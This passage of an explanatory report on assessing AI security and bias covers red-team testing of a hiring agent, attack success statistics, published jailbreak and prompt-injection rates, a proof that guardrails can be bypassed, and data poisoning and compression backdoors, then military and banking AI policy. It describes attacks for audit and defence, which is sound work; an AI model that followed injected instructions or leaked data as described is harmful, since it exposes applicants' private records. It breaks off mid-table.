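An attacker's budget covers time, money, computing power, skill and the number of attempts. This test has a budget of two testers, ten working days and 5,000 submissions. Real attackers may have more, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck would find.

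The testers start with known attacks, see which ones the agent resists, and adapt their approach, because many defences work well only against the attacks their designers had in mind. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Anthropic models, found that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive, while fixed disguises for a forbidden request almost never worked. A company that only replayed a list of known attacks could therefore get a nearly perfect result for a model with real weaknesses.

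The assessor should define a successful attack before the tests start. The dishonest applicant succeeds if an unsuitable CV reaches the shortlist, and the thief succeeds if an outgoing email contains any other applicant's data. Success is harder to define when it depends on judgement, such as whether a chatbot's answer really helps someone do harm. The June version of the outside study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), counted a jailbreak as successful if at least two of three AI judges agreed. The later version required at least four of five.

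This change alone could lower the measured rate. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of calling a borderline answer a success, the answer would count as one 65% of the time under the first rule and 34% under the second. Anyone comparing success rates from two reports should check that both used the same rule.

In ten days the testers get 14 unsuitable CVs onto the shortlist, and one attack makes the agent email another applicant's address to an outsider. The success rate is 15 in 5,000, or 0.3%, but that rate doesn't measure severity. Recruiters will probably notice an unsuitable candidate at the interview, whereas an attacker can repeat the address attack for every record in the database. The assessor therefore rates the address attack as critical and the other 14 successes as moderate.

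If the vendor blocked only the exact wording that caused the leak, an attacker would soon find another that worked. Vassilev and colleagues instead describe designing the system on the assumption that the model will misbehave when it receives malicious input. The vendor removes the agent's access to other applicants' records and makes it use a fixed template for emails. An injected instruction may still confuse the agent, but the agent can now leak much less data.

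For the retest, the testers repeat the 15 successful attacks, then spend three more days attacking the repair, because repeating the old attacks would show only that the vendor had stopped those 15 submissions. They also send the agent several hundred ordinary applications to check that the repair hasn't broken the parcel company's interview schedule.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the probability that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. A tester who makes 300 attempts without success can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

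If no attack succeeds, a tester can estimate an upper limit on the success rate by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. To support a rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success, and for 0.01% about 30,000.

Even a low rate gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. The table shows the probability of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
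|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A system that fails on 0.7% of attack attempts would pass a test of 300 attempts without a failure about one time in eight. About half of the attackers who each tried 100 times would break it. Limiting how often one person can submit inputs is therefore an effective defence, provided that attackers can't open more accounts.

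This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers learn from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. They also look for the weakest point instead of picking attacks at random. Once they find an attack that works, they can reuse and share it, and a system with a measured failure rate of 0.1% may then fail nearly every time.

Testers can also break the assumption by sending 300 rewordings of one idea, which is closer to one attack than to 300. The calculation fails altogether for a backdoor, because a million attempts without the secret trigger would all look fine. A report should therefore describe how varied the attacks were and how much skill and time the testers had, as well as the number of attempts.

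### Attack success rates measured in 2026

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, documents released with a model. VentureBeat reported the February figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) summarised the June card for Fable 5. The table adds a result from the outside jailbreak study. All the models are Anthropic's, so the table does not show how developers compare.

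| Model | Attack and setting | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection, restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Adaptive prompt injection, coding | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
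| Fable 5 | Adaptive prompt injection, coding | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | Strongest adaptive jailbreak | 11.5% of 7,826 harmful requests | *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* |

How well a model resists attack depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in the coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded on a graphical interface, where an agent works through windows and buttons. The coding result is therefore not useful to a buyer whose agent will fill in web forms. Even for coding, 200 independent attempts without a success would support only the claim that the attack success rate is below 1.5%.

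The figures for the graphical interface also show how misleading it can be to assume that attempts are independent. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 79% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% by the 200th. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some test scenarios and almost never in others, so repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from failures would have the opposite effect, raising the success rate relative to the formula.

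Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.41% is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so a buyer needs to know how this rate was calculated. If it is the rate for a single attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far more resistant.

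Outside benchmarks help because the developer does not choose the attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. This is evidence that newer models resist such attacks better. But whether the rate is low enough for an agent that can read 20,000 people's addresses depends on what the agent can do with them.

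### Why a security certificate ages quickly

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. That may suit a set of management procedures, but it is much too long for a claim about attack resistance, because a model can be replaced within months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. A certificate for the June model would have been two versions out of date after five months.

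The result can go out of date even if the model does not change, because somebody may invent a new attack soon after the test. Small technical changes to the model can also invalidate the result. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper machines or phones. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful once compressed, because an attacker had exploited the compression method.

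A useful certificate identifies the exact model, any compression, the filters, the tools the agent can use and the dates of the tests. It also lists the events that would invalidate it. For the parcel company's agent, these could be a new language model, a new tool or permission, a change to the filters, or a published attack that works on similar systems. Expiry after, say, three months would cover changes that nobody noticed.

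### What NIST's June 2026 proof shows

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of AI security. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who also leads the taxonomy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which is about the limits of proof, to the guardrails that decide which prompts an AI system accepts. A journal published the final version in May 2026.

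Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. One such statement is that no program of *n* bits or fewer can produce a certain forbidden prompt. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them but only finitely many programs that short. If the checker could verify the statement for any prompt, a small program could search through all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof of such a statement, and then print the prompt it was about. For large *n*, this program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify any such statement for large *n*, although many are true.

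Vassilev concludes from this that for any fixed, finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompts will get past it. A second theorem extends the argument to real systems, which limit the length of prompts but still accept far too many for anyone to test them all.

The unprovable statement concerns the length of a program, though, not whether a prompt is harmful, so drawing a conclusion about harmful prompts takes an additional argument. For instance, the theorem would still apply to a guardrail that blocked every prompt, even though no attack could get through. Such a system would be useless, so the conclusion remains plausible for systems that have to answer people. Vassilev and colleagues also support it with an earlier finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour.

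The proof gives an auditor reason to distrust a vendor who claims that a product is immune to all prompt attacks. It does not provide a success rate for any product, a working attack, or an estimate of how long an attacker would need to find one. A vendor's claim of "no success in 3,000 attempts by these methods" is consistent with the proof.

The proof also doesn't show that continuous monitoring is enough, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite and the same limit applies after every update. The case for monitoring is economic. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds, with the aim of reaching a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". That is a sensible aim, but finding out whether a company has reached it requires testing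 rather than a mathematical proof.

### Where security and bias work meet

Developers can make a model more resistant to attack through adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that optimising a system for resistance to attack can reduce its accuracy and fairness. Optimising for accuracy alone tends to harm resistance and fairness.

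*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement, from a model that sorts small pictures into ten classes. After adversarial training, the model correctly classified 93% of cars but only 65% of cats on ordinary pictures. Under attack, the figures fell to 67% and 17%. The data contained equal numbers of each class, so a shortage of cat pictures did not cause the gap. The classes were not groups of people, and the model was far smaller than those of 2026, so auditors cannot use these figures to predict the gap in a modern face-matching tool. The figures are still a good reason to measure accuracy for each group before and after adversarial training.

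Vassilev lists rare dialects among the ways to get a harmful request past a guardrail. A developer might respond by treating unusual language as suspicious, which would also catch people who normally write that way. Older filters for offensive language had this fault. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English.

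Suppose the parcel company's agent shortlists 40% of applicants who write standard English and 40% of those who write in a regional dialect. The vendor then adds a filter that discards suspicious CVs before the agent scores them. The filter wrongly discards 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the selection rates fall to 39.6% and 36%, and the impact ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.91. The bias audit has to include everyone who applied, because the discarded CVs never received a score and an auditor who looked only at the agent's scores would still report 1.00.

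An attacker can also create bias on purpose, by adding false records to the training data that could teach the tool to reject qualified applicants from one group. If that group makes up 5% of applicants and its false rejection rate rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%. A security team that watches the overall rate might attribute that increase to chance, but a routine comparison between groups would catch the bias.

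A common way to correct bias can make such poisoning easier. When a group has few records, developers sometimes give each one more weight in training. If 500 records from a small group count as much as 9,500 from everyone else, each of the 500 has 19 times the influence of a record from outside the group. A false record that an attacker adds to the group gets the same extra weight, so the vendor should check the source of those records with particular care.

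Bias auditors also create data that attackers might want to steal, since a file of applicants' race, sex or disability is more sensitive than the CVs alone. The auditor can store the group labels separately, replace names with codes, and let only a few people join the two files. Published results can also reveal what happened to individuals. If a table shows that the tool rejected all three blind applicants, anyone who knows one of them can tell that the tool rejected that person.

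Security testers like to keep their evidence so that others can repeat a test, but privacy rules may require the bias auditor to delete applicants' personal data. The auditor can still keep the counts for each group, the code that calculated them and the version of the tool. Others can then check the arithmetic and repeat the method on new applicants, though not on the original ones.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together whenever developers propose a new defence, and comparing the options on all of them. A company can then discard the options that are worse on every property. To follow this advice, the parcel company would rerun the group comparison after every security repair, and the attack tests after every change made to reduce bias.

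## How defence weighs security against ethics and bias

Armed forces have stronger reasons than employers to test their AI for bias and resistance to attack, because an enemy will try to deceive their systems and a mistake can kill civilians. They also have stronger reasons to hurry, since the enemy may be building the same kind of system.

The US military set up its Responsible AI programme between 2020 and 2023 and changed its direction in January 2026. Three weeks earlier, Congress had written security requirements for military AI into law.

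### The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, in combat and elsewhere:

- **Responsible:** people use judgement and care, and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the system and can audit its data and methods.
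- **Reliable:** the system has defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Bias has a principle to itself, while resistance to attack is part of reliability.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, describes how the Pentagon tried to put the principles into practice. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense defined six priority areas, and in 2022 an implementation plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. According to the plan, Responsible AI can help the Pentagon move faster, because soldiers will adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

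In November 2023 the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, a website that guides project teams from the first idea to monitoring in use, with questions, worksheets and software tools. The toolkit draws on NIST's AI RMF, and using it is voluntary.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, is much stricter. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use.

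| Document | Force | Who reviews | Bias | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Department policy without a pass mark | No dedicated reviewer | One of the five principles | Part of the principle on reliability |
| Implementation plan (2022) | Tasks for named offices | The CDAO tracks progress | Tools and processes to apply the principle | The same |
| Toolkit (2023) | Voluntary | The project team | Questions and tools | Questions and tools |
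| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the department | Three senior officials, at two points | Applies the ethical principles | Weapons must work against an enemy who adapts |

Only the directive comes close to having all four parts of an enforceable requirement. It specifies who must apply for approval and who decides, and a weapon cannot go ahead without approval. Its criterion, "appropriate" judgement, is weaker because the Pentagon has never quantified it.

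The directive also has gaps. Some weapons need no senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Software that only suggests targets to an analyst is generally not a weapon under the directive, even if the analyst accepts almost every suggestion. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act increases congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the department's legal analysis.

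### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its current AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth redefined Responsible AI in one paragraph of the memorandum. He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department, and that it must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity and told it to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

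Hegseth did not withdraw the five principles of 2020, and GAO still described them as the basis of Responsible AI nine months later. He also did not say what to do with the principle on unintended bias. An official could read that principle as compatible with the memorandum, because a model that misjudges one group of people is not objective. A more cautious official might avoid the subject, since the word "equitable" now attracts attention.

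Defense One (2026) counted Responsible AI and ethics among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to eliminate, but the memorandum deals with them in a separate paragraph from its own list of blockers. That list includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and "Authorizations to Operate", the security approvals a system needs to run on a military network. The strategy therefore puts speed ahead of some security procedures as well as ethics.

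Two of the orders could greatly affect testing. One requires the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The two-week assessment of the parcel company's agent, with its retest and repairs, would have taken most of that time. The other lets a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The principles, the toolkit and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so the memorandum's wording would let the board waive them.

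The "any lawful use" term led to a dispute with Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the court's opinion. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused. In March he determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The Pentagon holds that a supplier's policies should not limit lawful military work. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that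 the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

### The offices that review and test

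The Responsible AI programme was already struggling before the new strategy. In November 2024 DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the CDAO was late in writing the department's AI policy, and that the delay had left the CDAO's own role unclear. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again", according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

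The CDAO has also lost some of its standing. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the implementation plan were still unfinished.

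GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

| Question about the system | Answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the priority areas of Responsible AI? | 4 said no |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 said yes, 4 said no |
| Will anyone monitor its output continuously after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |

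Ten systems are too few to represent the department, which had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, so the January strategy cannot have caused these gaps. The gaps matter for security as much as for bias, because an office that has not identified any operational risks has probably not considered how an enemy might attack the system. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but GAO lists both recommendations as open.

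The Pentagon has also cut independent testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports separately from the teams that develop them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. Congress has since protected some red teams, which test weapons by attacking them. Under section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act, the secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

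### Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets policy for the US military. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections set requirements for AI security and assessment.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon must produce | A department-wide AI security policy | A security framework for AI it acquires, with contract requirements | A standard way to assess AI models |
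| Who must follow it | The department | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | The department |
| Bias and ethics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Compliance with ethical principles" |
| Deadlines in 2026 | Policy by 16 June; report by 31 August | Status update by 16 June | Assessment team by 1 June |
| Later deadlines | None | None for the framework itself | Lead offices by 1 January 2027; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |

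U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats that the policy must address, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, data leakage, model tampering and attacks through suppliers. It also lists "model serialization attacks", in which code hidden in a saved model file runs when somebody opens it. The list omits evasion attacks, such as painting a truck to fool a drone's camera, but it is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon can add them. The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training, and adopt frameworks that industry recognises.

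For contractors, the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters most. Its framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The most capable systems should have protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

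In the earlier example, CMMC covers the photographs and repair manuals that the crack-detection company keeps for the military. Section 1513 would extend protection to the weights of the company's AI model (the numbers it learned in training), its source code, training data and methods, and the software that tests it. A thief who took only the weights could practise attacks on a private copy until one worked, then use that attack on the real system.

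Congress also required a cost-benefit test. Before imposing requirements on contractors, the secretary must weigh how much the rules would slow AI development against how much they would reduce security risks. The secretary must also design the rules so that officials can compare the options openly. A small firm could use the test to argue against controls that suit only the largest models. But the test has no fixed weights, so a secretary who believes that "speed wins" can justify light requirements.

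The framework would bind companies only after the Pentagon changed its contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC took years to get from an act of Congress to contracts. Once the rules changed, false claims of compliance could lead to the same liability as a false CMMC score, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* expects such requirements to become "prime targets" for enforcement. Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on CMMC as far as feasible, but the Pentagon suspended that programme's outside assessments in July 2026. Unless they resume, contractors may have to assess their own AI security as well.

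Of the three sections, only U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) covers ethics. It requires a team under the head of the CDAO to write a framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and "compliance with ethical principles". The section does not specify the principles, but the Congressional Research Service takes the phrase to mean the department's own. If so, the statute gives some support to the duty to minimise unintended bias.

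The Pentagon must then assess every "major" AI system by January 2028. A system is major if it is connected to an important information system, has at least 500 users a year in the department, and supports military operations or the department's other work. Software that 600 managers use to rank job applicants could qualify, but a target-recognition model that 200 drone operators use would not. The number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a weapon can do, though Congress probably set the threshold to keep the workload manageable.

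Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says that section 1513 "closes a dangerous gap" and that section 1533 makes oversight lasting. The group lobbied for section 1513 and helped to keep section 1533 in the final act. Its optimism about section 1533 depends on the CDAO having enough staff to do the work, but the office has been unable to fill its Responsible AI posts.

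### Missed or unpublished deadlines, and the 2027 bill

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the assessment team due on 1 June, delivered the policy and status update due on 16 June, or submitted the report due on 31 August. Three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still owed. The Pentagon may have met the deadlines by sending documents to the congressional committees without publishing them, but contractors have no public copy and so cannot yet prepare for specific AI security requirements.

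The fiscal 2027 act is not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. The House published its own version the same day, and the two still differ, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The title on research and testing in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has several sections on security and testing, but none of its headings mentions bias or ethics. Section 234 would create a pilot programme for software that automatically manages the security of AI systems' data, and section 219 concerns protecting weapons against cyberattack. Section 212 deals with the deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of the office's annual reports, and section 218 with an alternative route for testing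 selected programmes.

Other proposals that year included a House Armed Services Committee draft with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Contractors should check the final act for the reporting duties in particular, because these would apply to incidents long before the section 1513 framework is ready.

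### Three ways to rank security and bias

People who put security first start from the fact that an enemy will attack and will keep using any weakness that works, so they consider a fair system worse than useless if the enemy controls it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

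Others reply that bias is itself an operational fault. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking. Mistakes also waste weapons, turn the population against the army and make allies reluctant to share intelligence. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for an attacker. In its review, the Pentagon blamed confirmation bias, among other errors. A model with a similar bias could repeat this human error on every flight. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress asks Congress to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations together.

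The third approach treats bias and vulnerability to attack as failures of reliability. Directive 3000.09 is already close to this approach, because its definition of a failure includes enemy jamming and decoys as well as software errors and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Engineers can then judge all of these problems by whether the weapon does its job in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

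### A target-recognition model trained on the wrong images

Suppose a developer trains a model to find trucks carrying rocket launchers in drone images. The training images are 95% desert and 5% farmland. An army then uses the model in a farming region, where trucks often carry long irrigation pipes that look like rocket tubes from above.

| | Desert | Farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian trucks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
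| Civilian trucks wrongly flagged | 10 | 120 |
| Launchers | 20 | 20 |
| Launchers found | 18 | 15 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 64% | 11% |

If the developer's test images have the same mix of desert and farmland, the overall false alarm rate looks good at about 1.6%, even though eight out of nine alerts in the farming region are for civilians. Analysts will waste most of their time on farmers' trucks or, under pressure, approve a strike on one.

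The enemy can also exploit the fault without stealing the model or breaking into a network, by loading pipes onto cheap trucks to draw fire away from the real launchers. A bias audit that compared terrains would find this weakness, which a security team would miss if it tested decoys only in the desert.

The army could raise the score at which the model gives an alert. Suppose this cuts the false alarms in farmland from 120 to 30 but also reduces the launchers found from 15 to 8. Fewer civilians are at risk, but the launchers the model misses can fire on the army's own troops. The developer instead adds several thousand farmland images, which improves both figures. Testers then hang printed netting over the launchers, and the model misses most of them. The developer retrains it on pictures of netting, but farmers use nets to hold down their loads, so the false alarms rise again.

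| Version, tested in farmland | Launchers found without netting | Launchers found under netting | Civilian trucks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 120 of 1,000 |
| With more farmland images | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 1,000 |
| With farmland and netting images | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 70 of 1,000 |

A team that put security first would choose the third version, and a team that cared only about civilians would choose the second. The reliability approach leads to a requirement that covers both:

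> In every terrain in Annex A, with and without each countermeasure in Annex B, the model shall find at least 80% of launchers and wrongly flag no more than 2% of civilian trucks.

None of the three versions meets this requirement. The second fails under netting and the third flags too many civilians, so the developer has to keep working or the army has to restrict where it uses the model. (A real test would need far more than 20 launchers, for the same reasons that small samples mislead in a bias audit.)

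The requirement works only because it has two separate limits. With 1,000 civilian trucks and 20 launchers, a model that never gave an alert would be right 98% of the time but would miss every launcher. How many wrongly flagged civilians are acceptable for each launcher found is a legal and moral decision, which an engineer cannot derive from the idea of reliability. Commanders and lawyers should make that decision before they see the results.

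For weapons, the third approach is the most useful basis for testing, provided that harm to civilians has its own limit. It works less well for other military uses of AI. Software that recommends officers for promotion may rely on past judgements that were biased, and a surveillance system can work perfectly while being used to watch people who should not be watched.

The January strategy does not forbid the developer from collecting pictures of farmland, since a model's answers are not truthful if it mistakes pipes for rockets. The greater danger is that a unit receives the model before anyone has tested it in the region where it will operate.

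### British and NATO policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principle on bias and harm requires those in charge of a system to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms, at the start and as the system learns or moves to a new setting. The reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The farmland example would come under both principles, because the army moved a model to a place it had not been trained for.

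In November 2024 the ministry added a directive, JSP 936, on "dependable" AI. It turns the principles into instructions for the ministry's staff and makes a senior officer in each main part of the organisation responsible for applying them. Like the American Directive 3000.09, it is an internal rule, so outsiders cannot sue to enforce it, but it is broader because it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons.

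NATO members agreed on six principles for AI in defence in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO later created a Data and AI Review Board to help members apply them and to develop a certification standard. Its revised 2024 strategy called for shared testing arrangements. The principles are political commitments, and NATO cannot fine a member or withdraw a weapon from service, so each country decides how strictly to check its own systems.

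All these policies give bias its own principle and treat security as part of reliability, as the Pentagon did in 2020. The January 2026 strategy has shifted US emphasis away from that of its allies, although the older US principles remain similar to theirs. This could cause problems in joint operations. If a British unit wants to use an American model, its officers still have to apply JSP 936, and they may have to run their own bias tests if the supplier has tested only for speed, accuracy and "objectivity".

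### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. A company that sells the truck-recognition model only to European armies therefore needs no conformity assessment, CE mark or technical file under the act, even though a CV-scoring tool needs all three.

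EU lawmakers excluded military AI from the AI Act because national security is the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and because they considered international law a more suitable framework for weapons and military operations. All EU members are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each country to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The review can consider whether the weapon distinguishes civilians from soldiers. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the protocol does not prescribe any test of bias or resistance to attack.

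The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the company also sells the truck model to a border police force, it has to comply with the act as the provider of a system with a civilian purpose. Whether the system is high-risk depends on what the police use it for. If an army lends its copy to the police, the organisation that uses the model for policing has to make sure the model complies.

A supplier with both kinds of customer may therefore already have a technical file containing the results of its bias and security tests. The act does not require a military buyer to ask for that file, but the buyer can make it a condition of the contract. The buyer would still have to test the model against camouflage and decoys, since a police force has little reason to pay for those tests.

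## How banks, health care and power grids weigh security and bias

Civilian agencies regulate banks, hospitals and power companies, and some can fine them or keep a product off the market. The technical rules in these sectors grew out of concerns about bank losses, patient injuries from medical devices, and power outages. Protection against discrimination came mostly from separate civil rights laws.

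### How banks validate models

A bank's model turns data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. In the financial crisis of 2008, many banks relied on models that badly underestimated their losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. They advised banks to have models checked by people who had not built them and had no stake in whether the models were approved.

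The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and kept this basic method. Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model to approve personal loans. A validator first examines the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its data, assumptions and method suit its purpose, and then compares its predictions with what borrowers did, which bankers call outcomes analysis. After approving the model, the bank keeps monitoring it, since a model built in good times may fail in a recession. The guidance calls this kind of criticism "effective challenge", and the critic needs expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

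After two years, the validator has these results:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 260 (4.3%) |
| Women | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 120 (3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 380 (3.8%) | 380 (3.8%) |

The model overestimates the risk of lending to women and underestimates the risk of lending to men. She would miss this if she looked only at the bottom row, where the forecast is perfect. The bank has probably turned away some women who would have repaid, but they do not appear in the table because it covers only people who got loans.

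SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general. A bank could therefore consider a model's validation complete and leave a difference in its results between men and women to the fair-lending staff.

### What SR 26-2 changed

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
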